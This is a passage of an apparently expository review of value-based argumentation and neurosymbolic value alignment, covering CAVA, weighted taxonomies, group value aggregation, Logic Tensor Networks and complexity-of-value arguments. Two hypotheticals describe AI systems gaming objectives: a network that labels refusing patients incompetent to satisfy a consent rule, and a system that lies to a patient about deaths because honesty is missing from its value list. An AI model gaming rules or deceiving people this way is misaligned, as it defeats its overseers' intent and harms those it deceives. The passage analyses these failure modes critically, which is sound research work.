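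Given {R} in the debate between R and L, the algorithm returns "autonomy above wellbeing". Adding C to the debate makes the algorithm fail for {R}, because nothing in that set attacks C. It also fails for {R, C}, because C attacks R and both promote autonomy. A doctor who accepts that the patient was incompetent therefore cannot justify withholding treatment by ranking the two values differently.

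The ranking itself can also be argued about. In Modgil and Bench-Capon's version, the statement "autonomy ranks above wellbeing" is an argument that attacks L's attack on R, and the opposite statement attacks R's attack on L. A reasoner can use further arguments, such as an appeal to hospital policy, to decide between the two. They prove that a program can rewrite this layered debate as one of Dung's ordinary frameworks without changing which of the original arguments a reasoner accepts.

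If no loop of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, each full ranking of the values gives a single preferred extension, which a program can find in time proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. Deciding whether any ranking would make an argument acceptable is much harder. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Trying every ranking quickly becomes impractical because k values have k! rankings, which is 3,628,800 for Schwartz's ten value types.

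### How CAVA builds arguments

In a value-based framework somebody has to write the arguments and decide which attack which. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *CAVA* (2026), derive both from a description of the decision. CAVA stands for Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment, and its lead author also led the review of value alignment research. A CAVA model has seven parts:

- Values are abstract concepts, such as conservation. A special root value sits above all the others.
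- Features are things that someone can observe or measure, such as the amount of water a garden uses.
- Options are the choices open to the agent.
- Influences are arrows from features to values, and from values to more general values.
- Perspectives are preference orderings.
- The feature evaluation function lists the possible states of each feature.
- The option outcome function gives the one state that each option produces for each feature.

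The influences form a graph without loops, much like Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy with the arrows reversed. Every feature must influence some value, and every path must end at the root. A value can receive arrows from features or from other values, but not from both. The root can represent an ultimate good such as utility, or it can just mark the point where the designer stops modelling, even if the values below it have nothing in common.

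Perspectives work at two levels. A feature-level perspective orders the states of one feature according to one value. For example, under conservation, using no water ranks above using some. A value-level perspective orders the things that influence a value. At the root, it can rank functioning above conservation. Both kinds are partial orders, so a designer may leave pairs unranked.

A context in CAVA lists elements to add to the model and elements to remove from it. It becomes active, and makes these changes, when all its conditions are true. The default context has no conditions, so it is always active. If two active contexts conflict, CAVA applies the more specific one, meaning the one whose conditions include all the other's conditions and at least one more. A context in Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy changes only the importance of nodes, but a CAVA context can also add or remove values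 and features.

This rule leaves some conflicts unresolved. Suppose one context applies in rain and another during a hosepipe ban, and they rank the same two values differently. Neither set of conditions includes the other, so the definitions provide no combined model for a rainy day during a ban. Adding a third context for "rain and ban" does not help, because the first two would still be active and in conflict. The designer has to rewrite the conditions so that the two contexts never apply together.

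An argument in CAVA contains an option, a feature and an explanation, which is a path from that feature up to the root. Argument X attacks argument Y under these conditions:

1. Their explanations share a value.
2. The model contains a perspective that applies where the two explanations meet at that value.
3. That perspective does not favour Y's side over X's.

If the explanations share several values, the program checks them from the most concrete to the most abstract, and the first perspective that favours Y ends X's attack. As in Bench-Capon's rule, X needs no advantage over Y to attack it.

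An argument is acceptable if it attacks every argument that attacks it. This is stricter than Dung's definition, under which other arguments can counterattack on its behalf. An option is credulously acceptable if at least one acceptable argument supports it. It is sceptically acceptable if substituting it for the rival option in any acceptable argument for a rival always produces another acceptable argument. McKinlay and colleagues regard a credulously acceptable option as worth considering and a sceptically acceptable one as ideal.

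### The garden sprinkler

McKinlay and colleagues illustrate CAVA with an automatic sprinkler that can switch on or stay off. It serves two values: functioning, which favours a watered garden, and conservation, which favours using no water. By default, the root ranks functioning above conservation. The example has four possible arguments.

| Argument | Option | Value | Outcome in dry weather | Outcome in rain |
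|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | On | Functioning | Garden watered | Garden watered |
| A2 | Off | Functioning | Garden not watered | Garden watered |
| A3 | On | Conservation | Some water used | Some water used |
| A4 | Off | Conservation | No water used | No water used |

In the rain context, staying off has a different outcome because the rain will water the garden anyway, and functioning is no longer ranked above conservation. Applying the definition of an attack to every pair gives the following results.

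| Pair | Where they meet | Dry weather | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | Functioning | A1 attacks A2 | Each attacks the other |
| A3 and A4 | Conservation | A4 attacks A3 | A4 attacks A3 |
| A1 and A4 | Root | A1 attacks A4 | No attack |
| A2 and A3 | Root | A2 attacks A3 | No attack |
| A1 and A3 | Root | A1 attacks A3 | No attack |
| A2 and A4 | Root | A2 attacks A4 | No attack |

In dry weather, A1 attacks A2 because a watered garden ranks higher under functioning, and A2 cannot attack back for the same reason. A4 attacks A3 because using no water ranks higher under conservation. The other four attacks come from the ranking at the root, which places any argument from functioning above any argument from conservation. The paper mentions only the attack of A1 on A4. Each of the last two pairs in the table contains two arguments for the same option, which is odd, but the definition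 allows this.

No other argument attacks A1, and every other argument has an attacker that it does not attack back. A1 is therefore the only acceptable argument. Switching on is sceptically acceptable and staying off is not acceptable at all, so the sprinkler waters the garden.

When it rains, the root no longer has a perspective, so all the attacks at the root disappear. A4 still attacks A3, and A3 does not attack A4. The paper is inconsistent about the remaining pair, A1 and A2. According to the text, A1 does not attack A2 in rain because both options leave the garden watered. Under the formal definition, however, an attack fails only if the perspective favours the target, and functioning does not favour "watered" over "watered". A1 and A2 therefore attack each other.

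The acceptable options are the same on either reading. If there is no attack between A1 and A2, neither needs a defence. If they attack each other, each answers its attacker, which is all that CAVA requires. A1, A2 and A4 are acceptable both ways. Switching on is credulously acceptable because of A1, but not sceptically acceptable, because replacing "off" with "on" in A4 gives A3, which is unacceptable. Staying off is sceptically acceptable, because replacing "on" with "off" in A1 gives A2. The sprinkler stays off. (Under Dung's definitions the discrepancy would matter, since two arguments that attack each other cannot belong to the same conflict-free set.)

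The example depends more on removing the ranking. If the rain context changed only the outcome and left functioning above conservation, A1 and A2 would still be acceptable, but both would attack A4, which could not attack them back. Each option would then be sceptically acceptable, and the system would have no reason to save the water, even though the garden gets watered either way. A person who put functioning first would presumably use conservation to break the tie. In CAVA, a ranking at the root keeps the lower value from affecting the choice even when the higher value favours neither option.

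The treatment refusal case has the same structure, and a tie there would be more serious. Suppose autonomy favors not overriding an autonomous decision, wellbeing favors giving the treatment, and autonomy ranks first. For a competent patient, CAVA recommends withholding treatment. If we add a context for an incompetent patient, in which treatment no longer overrides an autonomous decision, both options satisfy autonomy. The ranking still prevents the life-saving benefit from counting, so treating and withholding are equally acceptable. CAVA recommends treatment over withholding only if the context also removes the ranking. The weighted taxonomy did not need this step because wellbeing kept its weight when autonomy was satisfied.

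### Weights and orders

These results follow from different assumptions about trade-offs. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner found that researchers use weights, total orders and partial orders to represent how much values matter. A total order ranks every pair of values, while a partial order may leave some pairs unranked.

| Representation | What people must supply | Assumption about trade-offs |
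|---|---|---|
| Weights | A number for each value, and a score for each option | A large enough gain in one value makes up for a loss in another |
| Total order | A rank for every value | The higher value prevails, whatever the amounts at stake |
| Partial order | A ranking of some pairs of values | The higher value prevails in ranked pairs, and other conflicts stay open |

Weights imply an exchange rate between values. In the taxonomy for the refusal case, autonomy had a weight of 0.9 and wellbeing 0.6, so a loss of 0.1 in autonomy cancels out a gain of 0.15 in wellbeing. Suppose a competent patient has refused treatment but would accept if asked once more. Asking would reduce respect for autonomy from 1 to 0.8 and raise wellbeing from 0 to 1. It therefore scores (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 1) / 2 = 0.66, while not asking scores 0.45. A value-based framework that ranks autonomy first would recommend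 not asking, because its rule for defeat does not depend on how much of each value is at stake.

People struggle to put numbers on their values, so a ranking is easier to obtain than numerical weights, but it contains less information. Ranking autonomy above wellbeing is consistent with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 and also with weights of 0.99 and 0.01, which would lead to different decisions in many cases.

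A partial order lets people leave values unranked when they cannot compare them, though philosophers disagree about whether any values are incomparable in principle. Bench-Capon and colleagues treat a partial order as shorthand for all the total orders compatible with it. If a hospital ranks both autonomy and wellbeing above cost but does not rank them against each other, two total orders remain. A program can try both and report whether the recommendation changes. The recommendation stays the same for the feverish patient, since C defeats R under either ranking, but it changes for a competent patient, and the program can then hand the decision to a person instead of choosing arbitrarily.

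Minimum thresholds are another way to rule out trade-offs. In Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, each agent scores a statement on each value and argues from it only if every score meets the agent's minimum for that value. If a statement scores 2 on each of two values and the agent's minimums are 1 and 3, the statement fails on the second value, however high its score on the first. This may suit values that work as constraints, such as a patient's right not to be deceived.

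Researchers can also rank whole situations instead of values. *Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design* (Verheij, 2016) represents a decision problem as a set of mutually exclusive cases and orders all of them, with ties allowed. A conclusion follows presumptively from some premises if it holds in one of the most preferred cases that fit those premises. In the refusal example, a hospital could prefer "competent and withhold" to "competent and treat", and "incompetent and treat" to "incompetent and withhold". The preferred action then depends on competence, and nobody has to rank autonomy against wellbeing in general. The list to rank is longer than a list of values, because ten independent yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations.

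### Combining several people's values

So far the ranking or the weights have belonged to one audience. A hospital or a town has many, and it often needs a single value system. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, treat the problem as one of minimising distance: the group's value system should be as close as possible to those of its members. A number p determines how the method combines the distances. For a single weight x and members' weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the task is:

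find the x that minimises Σ |x − wᵢ|^p

The answer is the median when p is 1 and the mean when p is 2. As p grows, the largest distance dominates the sum. In the limit, written p = ∞, the method minimises the largest distance, so the answer is the midpoint between the two extremes.

Suppose that three members of an ethics committee give autonomy weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9.

| p | Group weight | Distance from 0.2 | Distance from 0.3 | Distance from 0.9 | Total distance |
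|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (median) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 2 (mean) | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| ∞ (midpoint) | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The median favours the two members with similar views, and the one in the middle gets exactly the weight she wanted. The midpoint favours the member at 0.9, who is no further from the result than the member at 0.2. The mean lies between the median and the midpoint. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes p = 1 as utilitarian, because it minimises the total distance, and p = ∞ as egalitarian, because it limits the distance of the worst-off member.

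The choice of p can change a decision. If wellbeing is the only other value and the two weights must add up to 1, wellbeing outweighs autonomy when autonomy's weight is 0.30 or 0.47, but not when it is 0.55. Two of the three members put wellbeing first, so the egalitarian result of 0.55 goes against the majority. The egalitarian result is also the easiest to manipulate. If the third member claims a weight of 1.0 instead of 0.9, the median stays at 0.30, the mean rises from 0.47 to 0.50, and the midpoint rises from 0.55 to 0.60. Any choice of p is a judgment about fairness, and it should be as open to inspection as the weights.

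A single compromise may represent nobody well. The result of 0.55 is at least 0.25 away from every member of the committee. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues therefore let a population form several agreements. In their model, a value system contains a person's weights and also a table of judgments about how well each option serves each value, since two people can agree that safety matters and disagree about whether a private car is safe. Each person sets limits on how far an agreement may depart from their own weights and judgments. The procedure then repeats three steps:

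1. Everyone moves part of the way towards the people to whom they are linked.
2. Everyone also moves back towards their own original position.
3. The program cuts links between people who are further apart than either one's limits allow, and adds links between people who are close enough.

The links eventually settle into separate groups, and each group converges on a shared value system. The procedure doesn't require collecting everyone's data in one place.

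People who give one value a very high weight are pulled more strongly towards their original position. It is reasonable to assume that people resist compromise on what matters most to them, but this assumption has a large effect. With two values, a person who gives the first a weight of w pulls on the group's result with a strength of 1/(1 − w)² + 1/w². For the three committee members, the strengths are about 27, 13 and 101. If their limits were wide enough to keep them together, they would agree on a weight of about 0.71, well above the median, the mean and the midpoint. With narrower limits, the first two would settle on about 0.23 and the third would stay at 0.9.

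Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to value systems that other researchers had estimated from two surveys. One covered 876 participants in a consultation on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The widest limits produced one group, and successively tighter limits produced 3, 8 and 45. With eight groups, the option of becoming the country's supplier of sustainable energy came first in one group and last in another, a disagreement that a single consensus would have hidden.

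The other survey covered 36 European countries, which split into two groups at a middle setting. One group was mostly Western and leaned towards permissiveness. The other was mostly Eastern, but included Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity. The paper reports that the religious group viewed both divorce and adoption by same-sex couples more favourably, which is so surprising that the two groups' labels may have been swapped.

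In both surveys, people or countries ended up closer to their group's agreement than to the single consensus from Lera-Leri and colleagues' method. This is weak evidence for the new procedure, because almost any sensible division into smaller groups would have the same effect, and the distance would fall to zero if each group had only one member. A comparison with ordinary clustering into the same number of groups would be more informative. Having several agreements is also a problem when a town must adopt one policy. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest different policies for different areas, which would work only if people with similar values live near each other.

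Combining people's conclusions instead of their values can lose the reasons for a decision. Wallner and colleagues collect the arguments that every agent accepts. For example, two doctors may agree to continue a treatment and both reject the objection that it is futile, one because of a scan and the other because of a blood test. If neither accepts the other's evidence, the only argument they share is the one for continuing, which leaves the group without a shared answer to the objection.

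### Implementation and testing

Few of these models have been tested on realistic decisions. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers on value-based reasoning and found that the most common limitation was complexity, because many systems would need too much computation to operate in a real environment. The next most common was generality. Some researchers built a framework for one application, while others proposed an abstract one, illustrated it with a small example and left claims about its usefulness to future work. A typical example is the puzzle of a farmer who has to take seeds, a chicken and a dog across a river. Other papers discuss hiring, water policy and military operations, but using an example from a field does not test the model in that field.

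The review does not count working systems, because the form Morgan and Wyner filled in for each paper had no question about implementation or testing. Their sample also leans towards recent workshop papers, with 20 of the 57 coming from two specialist workshops. The review is reasonable evidence of which problems researchers recognise in their own work, but weaker evidence of how much software exists.

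McKinlay and colleagues leave a software implementation of CAVA to future work, so the sprinkler example is a calculation on paper. A working version would also need a way to determine the state of each feature, such as a rain sensor or a language model that reads medical notes.

Value-based argumentation has been applied for longer, mainly in law. Bench-Capon and colleagues modelled a series of real disputes over the ownership of animals, using 24 arguments. In one, a commercial fisherman had almost closed his net when a rival went through the gap and caught the fish, and the court found for the rival. Such cases show that the method can represent arguments lawyers have made. They are weaker evidence that it can predict decisions, because a researcher who already knows the outcome can look for a ranking of values that fits it. Experiments such as those in *Confronting value-based argumentation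 frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength* test whether ordinary people weigh arguments as the framework assumes.

Morgan and Wyner recommend that researchers build realistic dilemmas and datasets for comparing their methods. Weighted taxonomies, value-based frameworks and CAVA can lead to different choices even in the case of the feverish patient, and nobody has measured how often they would do so in real hospital cases.

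## Designs that join symbolic values to neural networks

A value taxonomy or an argumentation framework takes its facts as given. Sensors can supply some facts, such as whether it is raining, but not whether a feverish patient is competent to refuse treatment. The evidence of competence is in doctors' notes and conversations, which neural networks can process but symbolic rules cannot. Designers can connect neural networks to symbolic values in several ways, and their choice affects whether people can still read the values when the system makes a decision.

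### Four ways to connect rules and networks

The best-known classification of neurosymbolic systems, by Henry Kautz, has six types. Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, describe it as a scale of how closely a design integrates its neural and symbolic parts. The scale runs from ordinary neural networks to a complete merger that, according to Kautz, nobody had achieved. Closer integration isn't necessarily better for representing values, because nobody can read a rule once training has blended it into a network's weights. Four patterns matter most for this purpose.

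| Pattern | Data flow | Where the values are at the moment of decision | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules make the decision | Notes → network → facts → rules → decision | In readable rules | The network misreads a fact |
| Rules shape the training | Rules and data → training → network → decision | In the network's weights | The network satisfies the rules in an unintended way |
| Rules check a proposal | Notes → network → proposal → rules → approval or rejection | Partly in readable rules, partly in the weights | The checker approves bad proposals or rejects good ones |
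| People correct extracted rules | Network → extracted rules → correction → further training → network | In the weights, with a readable record beside them | The extracted rules misdescribe the network |

When rules make the decision in the treatment refusal case, the designer has to choose a cut-off for the network's numerical estimate of competence. If the cut-off is 0.5, the rules don't distinguish a patient with an estimate of 0.49 from one with an estimate of 0.02, although a doctor would want to examine the first patient again.

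The boundary between reading and deciding is often less clear than it appears in the table. *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026) describes a system that turns policy documents into graphs of arguments. It calls a language model to extract the arguments, settle how an ambiguous argument is framed, classify the kind of agency involved when a keyword search is inconclusive, and count an argument's internal contradictions. That count affects the argument's initial strength. Users can adjust the weights of the five components of strength with sliders, but the count is still the language model's judgment. The model must also supply a quotation from the document for each argument, which lets readers check that the claim is there but doesn't help them find claims the model missed.

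A language model can also make the final decision. In one method from *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026), a model scores the credibility of the evidence and a formal procedure works out which arguments are acceptable. A language model then receives the evidence, the scores and the procedure's results, and gives the answer. The formal results inform the answer but don't determine it, so a person who reads only the argument graph could misunderstand why the system gave that answer.

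A checker leaves even more of the decision-making to the network. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2025) applies the idea to CalFresh, California's food assistance programme. The framework links an automated system's reasons for an eligibility decision to rules drawn from the state's policy manual, which can expose a reason with no legal basis. However, a checker can only assess what it receives, so it cannot approve asking the patient again in the morning if the network never proposes that option.

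A high soundness score can also make a checker look better than it is. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* sets a target of at least 99 per cent soundness, defined as 1 − r, where r is the share of all decisions in which the checker wrongly declares something valid. This figure depends on how often the network proposes something that breaks the rules. If 8 proposals in 1,000 break them, a checker that approves everything scores 99.2 per cent. A checker that rejects everything scores 100 per cent, so the paper also aims for high recall, the share of valid content that the checker accepts. For rules about values, the share of rule-breaking proposals that the checker catches would be more informative.

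### Turning a rule into a training signal

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures its errors. To bring a rule into training, designers add a penalty to the loss when the network breaks the rule:

L = L_data + λ(1 − Sat)

L_data is the ordinary error on examples. Sat is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which the network satisfies the rules, and λ sets how much the rules count. Scaraggi and colleagues distinguish this method from two other ways of adding knowledge, which are building the rules into the network's structure and converting them into numerical vectors that the network trains on.

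Classical logic is a poor fit for the penalty, because a formula is either true or false. A small change in the weights usually leaves it as it was, so the training algorithm has no indication of which way to go. Logic Tensor Networks (LTNs), a framework that Artur d'Avila Garcez helped to develop, use fuzzy logic instead, in which truth can take any value between 0 and 1. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2024), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment*, explain the conversion:

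1. Each predicate, such as competent(p), becomes a function that outputs a number between 0 and 1. LTN researchers call this "grounding", though it links a symbol to a network rather than a value to something people can check.
2. Each logical connective becomes an arithmetic operation.
3. "For all" becomes a kind of average over the available examples.

One common choice of operations is:

- not a = 1 − a
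- a and b = a × b
- if a then b = 1 − a + a × b

Take the rule that doctors should not treat a competent patient who refuses:

refuses(p) ∧ competent(p) → ¬treat(p)

With these operations, its degree of truth for patient p simplifies to:

1 − refuses(p) × competent(p) × treat(p)

Suppose the network assigns 1 to the patient's refusal, 0.9 to the patient's competence and 0.8 to recommending treatment. The rule is then true to degree 0.28. For a feverish patient with a competence of 0.1 and the same values for refusal and treatment, it is true to degree 0.92. The ordinary mean of the two degrees is 0.60, and training can raise it gradually because every term changes smoothly with the network's weights.

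Training can raise the rule's truth in more than one way. For the first patient, cutting the recommendation from 0.8 to 0.1 would bring the rule's truth to 0.91. Cutting the estimate of competence from 0.9 to 0.1 would bring it to 0.92, and the network would still recommend treatment. A network could therefore learn to classify patients who refuse as incompetent, which satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the network learns concepts that fit the formulas but differ from what people mean by them. Training examples that record patients' actual competence would discourage the shortcut, so the rule depends on data to keep its meaning. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez acknowledge the problem and expect regular human inspection of the learned concepts to reduce it.

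Even without a shortcut, the rule affects the network only during training. The trained network doesn't use the rule when it produces an output for a new patient, and may break it.

### Querying and correcting a trained network

The same conversion can help people find out what a network has already learned. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, proposed querying a network in logic and feeding the corrections back into it. They call the full process the neurosymbolic cycle:

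1. Developers train a network on data.
2. A user writes logical formulas, and the LTN calculates how true each one is of the network's behaviour.
3. The user decides which behaviour is undesirable and adds formulas that rule it out.
4. Developers train the network further with those formulas as constraints, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

When a user wants to ask about a concept that is not among the network's outputs, they collect images with and without the concept and train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish the two sets using the network's internal activity. The probe's output then serves as the predicate.

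In their 2024 paper, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez queried GoogLeNet, an image classifier, about zebras. They trained probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and the horse family, using 150 images of each concept and as many negative examples. The formula "anything in the horse family with stripes is a zebra" was true to degree 0.98 over 3,000 images. A figure like this needs some interpretation, because LTNs use a generalised mean, in which the designer chooses how heavily large violations count:

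Sat = 1 − (mean of (1 − u)^k)^(1/k)

Here u is the formula's truth for one image. If 60 of the 3,000 images broke the rule completely and the rest satisfied it, the result would be 0.98 with k = 1 but about 0.86 with k = 2. Sixty complete failures would matter a great deal for a rule about consent.

The network also classified a quagga, an extinct animal with brown stripes, as a zebra. To illustrate a correction, the researchers added a rule that striped members of the horse family are not zebras unless they are black and white. After five more training iterations, the rule's truth value had risen from 0.09 to 0.94, and the network's "zebra" score for the quagga image was 0.08. The network still scored the image 0.97 as a striped member of the horse family, so it had not satisfied the rule by ceasing to detect the stripes.

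This example shows how quickly one readable rule can change a network. The rule was mistaken, because zoologists classify the quagga as a subspecies of zebra, so the example also shows that the method enforces mistaken rules as readily as correct ones. The published results cover only one rule and one animal, and they don't include the retrained network's accuracy on other images, where side effects would show up.

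The cycle's main test on a human value was an experiment on fairness between men and women, which the same researchers published in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI* (2021). They first used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, to look for signs of unequal treatment. They then divided women and men into risk classes, based on the network's own assessments, and added a constraint for each matching pair of classes. For a network that predicts whether borrowers will default, the constraint is:

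for all x in RF_i and y in RM_i: default(x) ↔ default(y)

RF_i is the women's i-th risk class, and RM_i is the men's. The double arrow requires the same prediction for both people. When the LTN aggregates by averaging, it requires only that the two classes default equally often.

The experiment used three real datasets, for predicting income, credit risk and reoffending. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez report that the constraints improved quantitative measures of fairness while the networks classified about as well as the best existing methods. These results are better evidence than an invented example, and they suggest that a readable constraint can be added without losing much accuracy. They don't establish that the resulting decisions were fair, because that depends on what the constraint means.

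The constraint's meaning depends on how the researchers form the classes. If a class contained everyone with an estimated risk between 20 and 30 per cent, a network that overestimated women's risk could place too many women in the high-risk classes and still satisfy the constraint, because it would treat everyone within a class alike. If a class contained the riskiest fifth of each gender, the constraint would push the network towards predicting the same overall default rate for men and women, even where the actual rates differ. This standard is called demographic parity. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from it alone which idea of fairness the network learned.

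### Value-Inspired AI

Constraints included in the training loss can no longer be read in the trained network. *Neurosymbolic Value-Inspired AI (Why, What, and How)* (Sheth and Roy, 2023) proposes an architecture that keeps explicit values available while the system runs. It extends the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between the fast, reflexive System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2. The architecture has four components.

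System 2 is a knowledge graph of social, cultural and ethical norms, together with a set of laws, policies and regulations. Sheth and Roy want experts and public institutions to define these values, a choice that raises its own questions of legitimacy. They set three requirements for the result:

- Unambiguous: the shared values have a precise interpretation, which people usually reach through repeated attempts at consensus.
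- Dynamic: the values can change as society changes, without much disruption to existing structures.
- Rationalizable: the definitions, and the ways of changing them, rest on principles of rational decision-making that outsiders can audit, as anyone can read a constitution.

The first two requirements are hard to meet together. A hospital that must reach consensus again whenever it changes its definition of competence will have a precise definition that is often out of date.

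System 1 is a neural network with a new kind of memory. Sheth and Roy argue that current training methods give a language model a static memory, which doesn't suit values that change. They want the network to separate general patterns from memories of particular episodes. General patterns would connect to general concepts in the graph, and episodes would connect to exceptions, such as a bird that can't fly. In the refusal case, the general pattern is that a high fever can cause confusion, and the episode is what this patient said at 3 a.m.

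The third component is a language for the two systems to share. Other neurosymbolic methods compress symbols into a network or extract symbols from one, whereas Sheth and Roy propose "abstraction logics" that would blend logical statements with a network's numerical representations. These logics must also represent time, because many values involve it, such as a country's targets for carbon emissions. Similarly, a refusal the patient made while lucid at noon may still count after she becomes confused at midnight. Sheth and Roy mention existing temporal logics as progress, but they don't define the syntax or rules of inference of the new logics.

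The fourth component, which they call metacognition, determines when to deliberate. A car can follow a familiar road without deliberating, but it may need to consult its values when a bicycle enters the lane and the alternative to hitting it is to swerve into oncoming traffic, though there may be no time to do so. This trigger is a weak point in the design because it has to detect that values are at stake before the system has consulted them. If it classifies a refusal as a routine note, the system never applies the rule about competence.

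Sheth and Roy argue that knowledge graphs can meet all three of their requirements. They rely on theoretical results about soundness, completeness, verifiability and decidability for the requirement that values be rationalizable. A reasoner is sound if it derives only conclusions that follow from the graph, and complete if it can derive all of them. Reasoning is decidable if some procedure always finishes with an answer. These properties do not depend on whether the graph matches what people value, and neither do the consistency checks on Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues' ontology.

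A hospital's knowledge graph might include the rule that patients over 75 are never competent to refuse treatment. If a lucid 80-year-old refuses an operation, a sound reasoner will validly derive from this rule that her refusal does not count. The rule is unambiguous and easy to change, but a better reasoner would derive the same result, so correcting the error requires someone to read the rule and object to it. The public scrutiny that Sheth and Roy call for could lead to such an objection, but no theorem about knowledge graphs guarantees that it will.

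The proposal is a road map, with no working system or test. Sheth and Roy cite progress on the separate components, including networks whose internal dynamics change over time, but acknowledge that combining them is unfinished. Their list of the parts a complete system would need is plausible, but they do not show whether those parts would work together.

### From policy text to decisions

CAVA, the framework behind McKinlay and colleagues' garden sprinkler example, is less ambitious. McKinlay's doctoral thesis at the University of Bath, *CAVA for Value Alignment* (2026), reports working software implementations of a pipeline that starts from policy documents. CAVA Press, the neural part, extracts value concepts from the text. CAVA Reasoning, the argumentation framework, then chooses between options. CAVA Bodega joins the two and returns a decision with an explanation.

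The thesis presents CAVA Bodega as the first complete pipeline from policy text to value-aligned decisions, and as a demonstration that the neurosymbolic approach is viable. Its abstract gives no accuracy figures to support the claim of viability. Testing that claim would require measuring how often CAVA Press finds the values that careful human readers find in the same policy, and how often the whole pipeline reaches a decision those readers would endorse. Success on the first measure would not guarantee success on the second, because one missing exception can reverse a decision.

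The thesis's most interesting finding is that making the symbolic components interpretable does not automatically make the whole system explainable. The sprinkler is a convenient test because its decision depends on a single fact about the weather. Suppose a language model reads the forecast "rain clearing before dawn, then dry all week" and wrongly records that it is raining at noon.

The rain context then becomes active, and CAVA Reasoning recommends leaving the sprinkler off, just as it would in real rain. Its explanation is that the garden will be watered and the system will use no water. The garden dries out because the reasoning, though valid, starts from a false fact. With the correct fact, the same rules would have switched the sprinkler on.

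In a hospital, the same kind of mistake could lead doctors to treat a patient against her will. Suppose her notes read "confused overnight, lucid since 6 a.m., refused antibiotics at 8 a.m." Because of the word "confused", the network records that she was not competent. Following its rules, the system then disregards her refusal and recommends treatment, explaining that she was not competent when she refused and that treatment will save her life. It would give the same explanation for a patient who was in fact incompetent, so a doctor could not detect the error by reading it.

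The thesis's finding therefore holds, though the readable part of the system is still useful. A doctor who distrusts the recommendation can see that it depends on the patient's competence and can talk to the patient. A network that went straight from the notes to "treat" wouldn't show the doctor what to check. But the explanation doesn't show why the network recorded the patient as incompetent, and it presents false facts in the same way as true ones. Omissions are even harder to notice, because if the network overlooks a signed statement of the patient's wishes, the explanation contains no false sentence for the doctor to check.

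Small error rates also add up. If a decision depends on five facts and the network reads each one correctly 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, all five are right in only about 77 per cent of cases. Only some mistakes would change the decision. To help find them, a program can reverse each fact in turn, rerun the symbolic rules and list the facts that change the recommendation. For the sprinkler, the list contains only the weather. For the patient, it would include competence, and the system could show the doctor that fact beside the sentence in the notes that the network took it from. This test covers only the facts the designer included, so it wouldn't reveal the missing statement of wishes.

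Unlike a misread fact about one patient, a misread policy can affect every case the policy covers. Suppose a hospital permits treatment without consent if the patient lacks capacity *and* the situation is an emergency, but the extraction step records "or". Any emergency patient who competently refuses could then be treated against their wishes, and the system's explanation would follow logically from the wrong rule. The hospital can catch this mistake by having someone compare the extracted rule with the policy once, before the system goes into use. Facts about patients can be misread in every new set of notes, so the hospital has to keep checking them.

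## Arguments about what explicit form captures and leaves out

A hospital can reduce misreadings of notes and policies with better software and more checking. Other objections to explicit values would remain even if the software read everything correctly, because they concern what people can write down. The usual arguments for explicit form need the same scrutiny.

### The complexity of value

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gave the best-known objection in *Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures* (2011). In outline:

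1. People have many values, which depend on one another and don't follow from any short principle.
2. A written list will therefore leave something out.
3. A capable system that pursues the listed values will sacrifice the unlisted ones whenever that raises its score.
4. Losing even one value can ruin the result.
5. So a capable system should not act on a written list.

Yudkowsky supports the fourth premise by imagining a system with almost every human value but no dislike of repetition. It might work out the best possible experience and replay it forever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supports the first premise in *Superintelligence* (2014). A programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness has to define happiness in simpler terms, then define those terms, until only operations a computer can perform remain. Bostrom compares this to vision, which feels effortless because people aren't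 aware of the processing behind it.

The weighted taxonomy for the treatment refusal case illustrates the third premise. For a competent patient, treating her against her will scored 0.30 and withholding treatment scored 0.45. Suppose the system can also propose its own options, and one is to tell her, falsely, that everyone who refused this treatment died in agony. She changes her mind and receives the treatment without anyone overriding a refusal. This option gets the highest score, 0.75, because the taxonomy omits honesty. The taxonomy gave a defensible answer when it had only two options to score, but a wider search made the answer worse.

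An engineer can add honesty to the list, but the list will still omit something else. A neurosymbolic design doesn't solve this problem, because someone still has to think of having a neural network check for deception. It helps more with Bostrom's point. If the network can recognise deception, nobody has to define it down to the level of machine operations, although part of the value's meaning is then stored in the network's weights.

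Nate Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem* (2016), prefers learning values to writing them down, but warns that training data can also leave out something important. If assessors never compare an honest reply with a persuasive lie, their comparisons contain no evidence against the lie. Soares suggests that a system should detect where its data leave a question open and ask about it. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may well reject the lie without such a comparison, which is an advantage over any written list of values.

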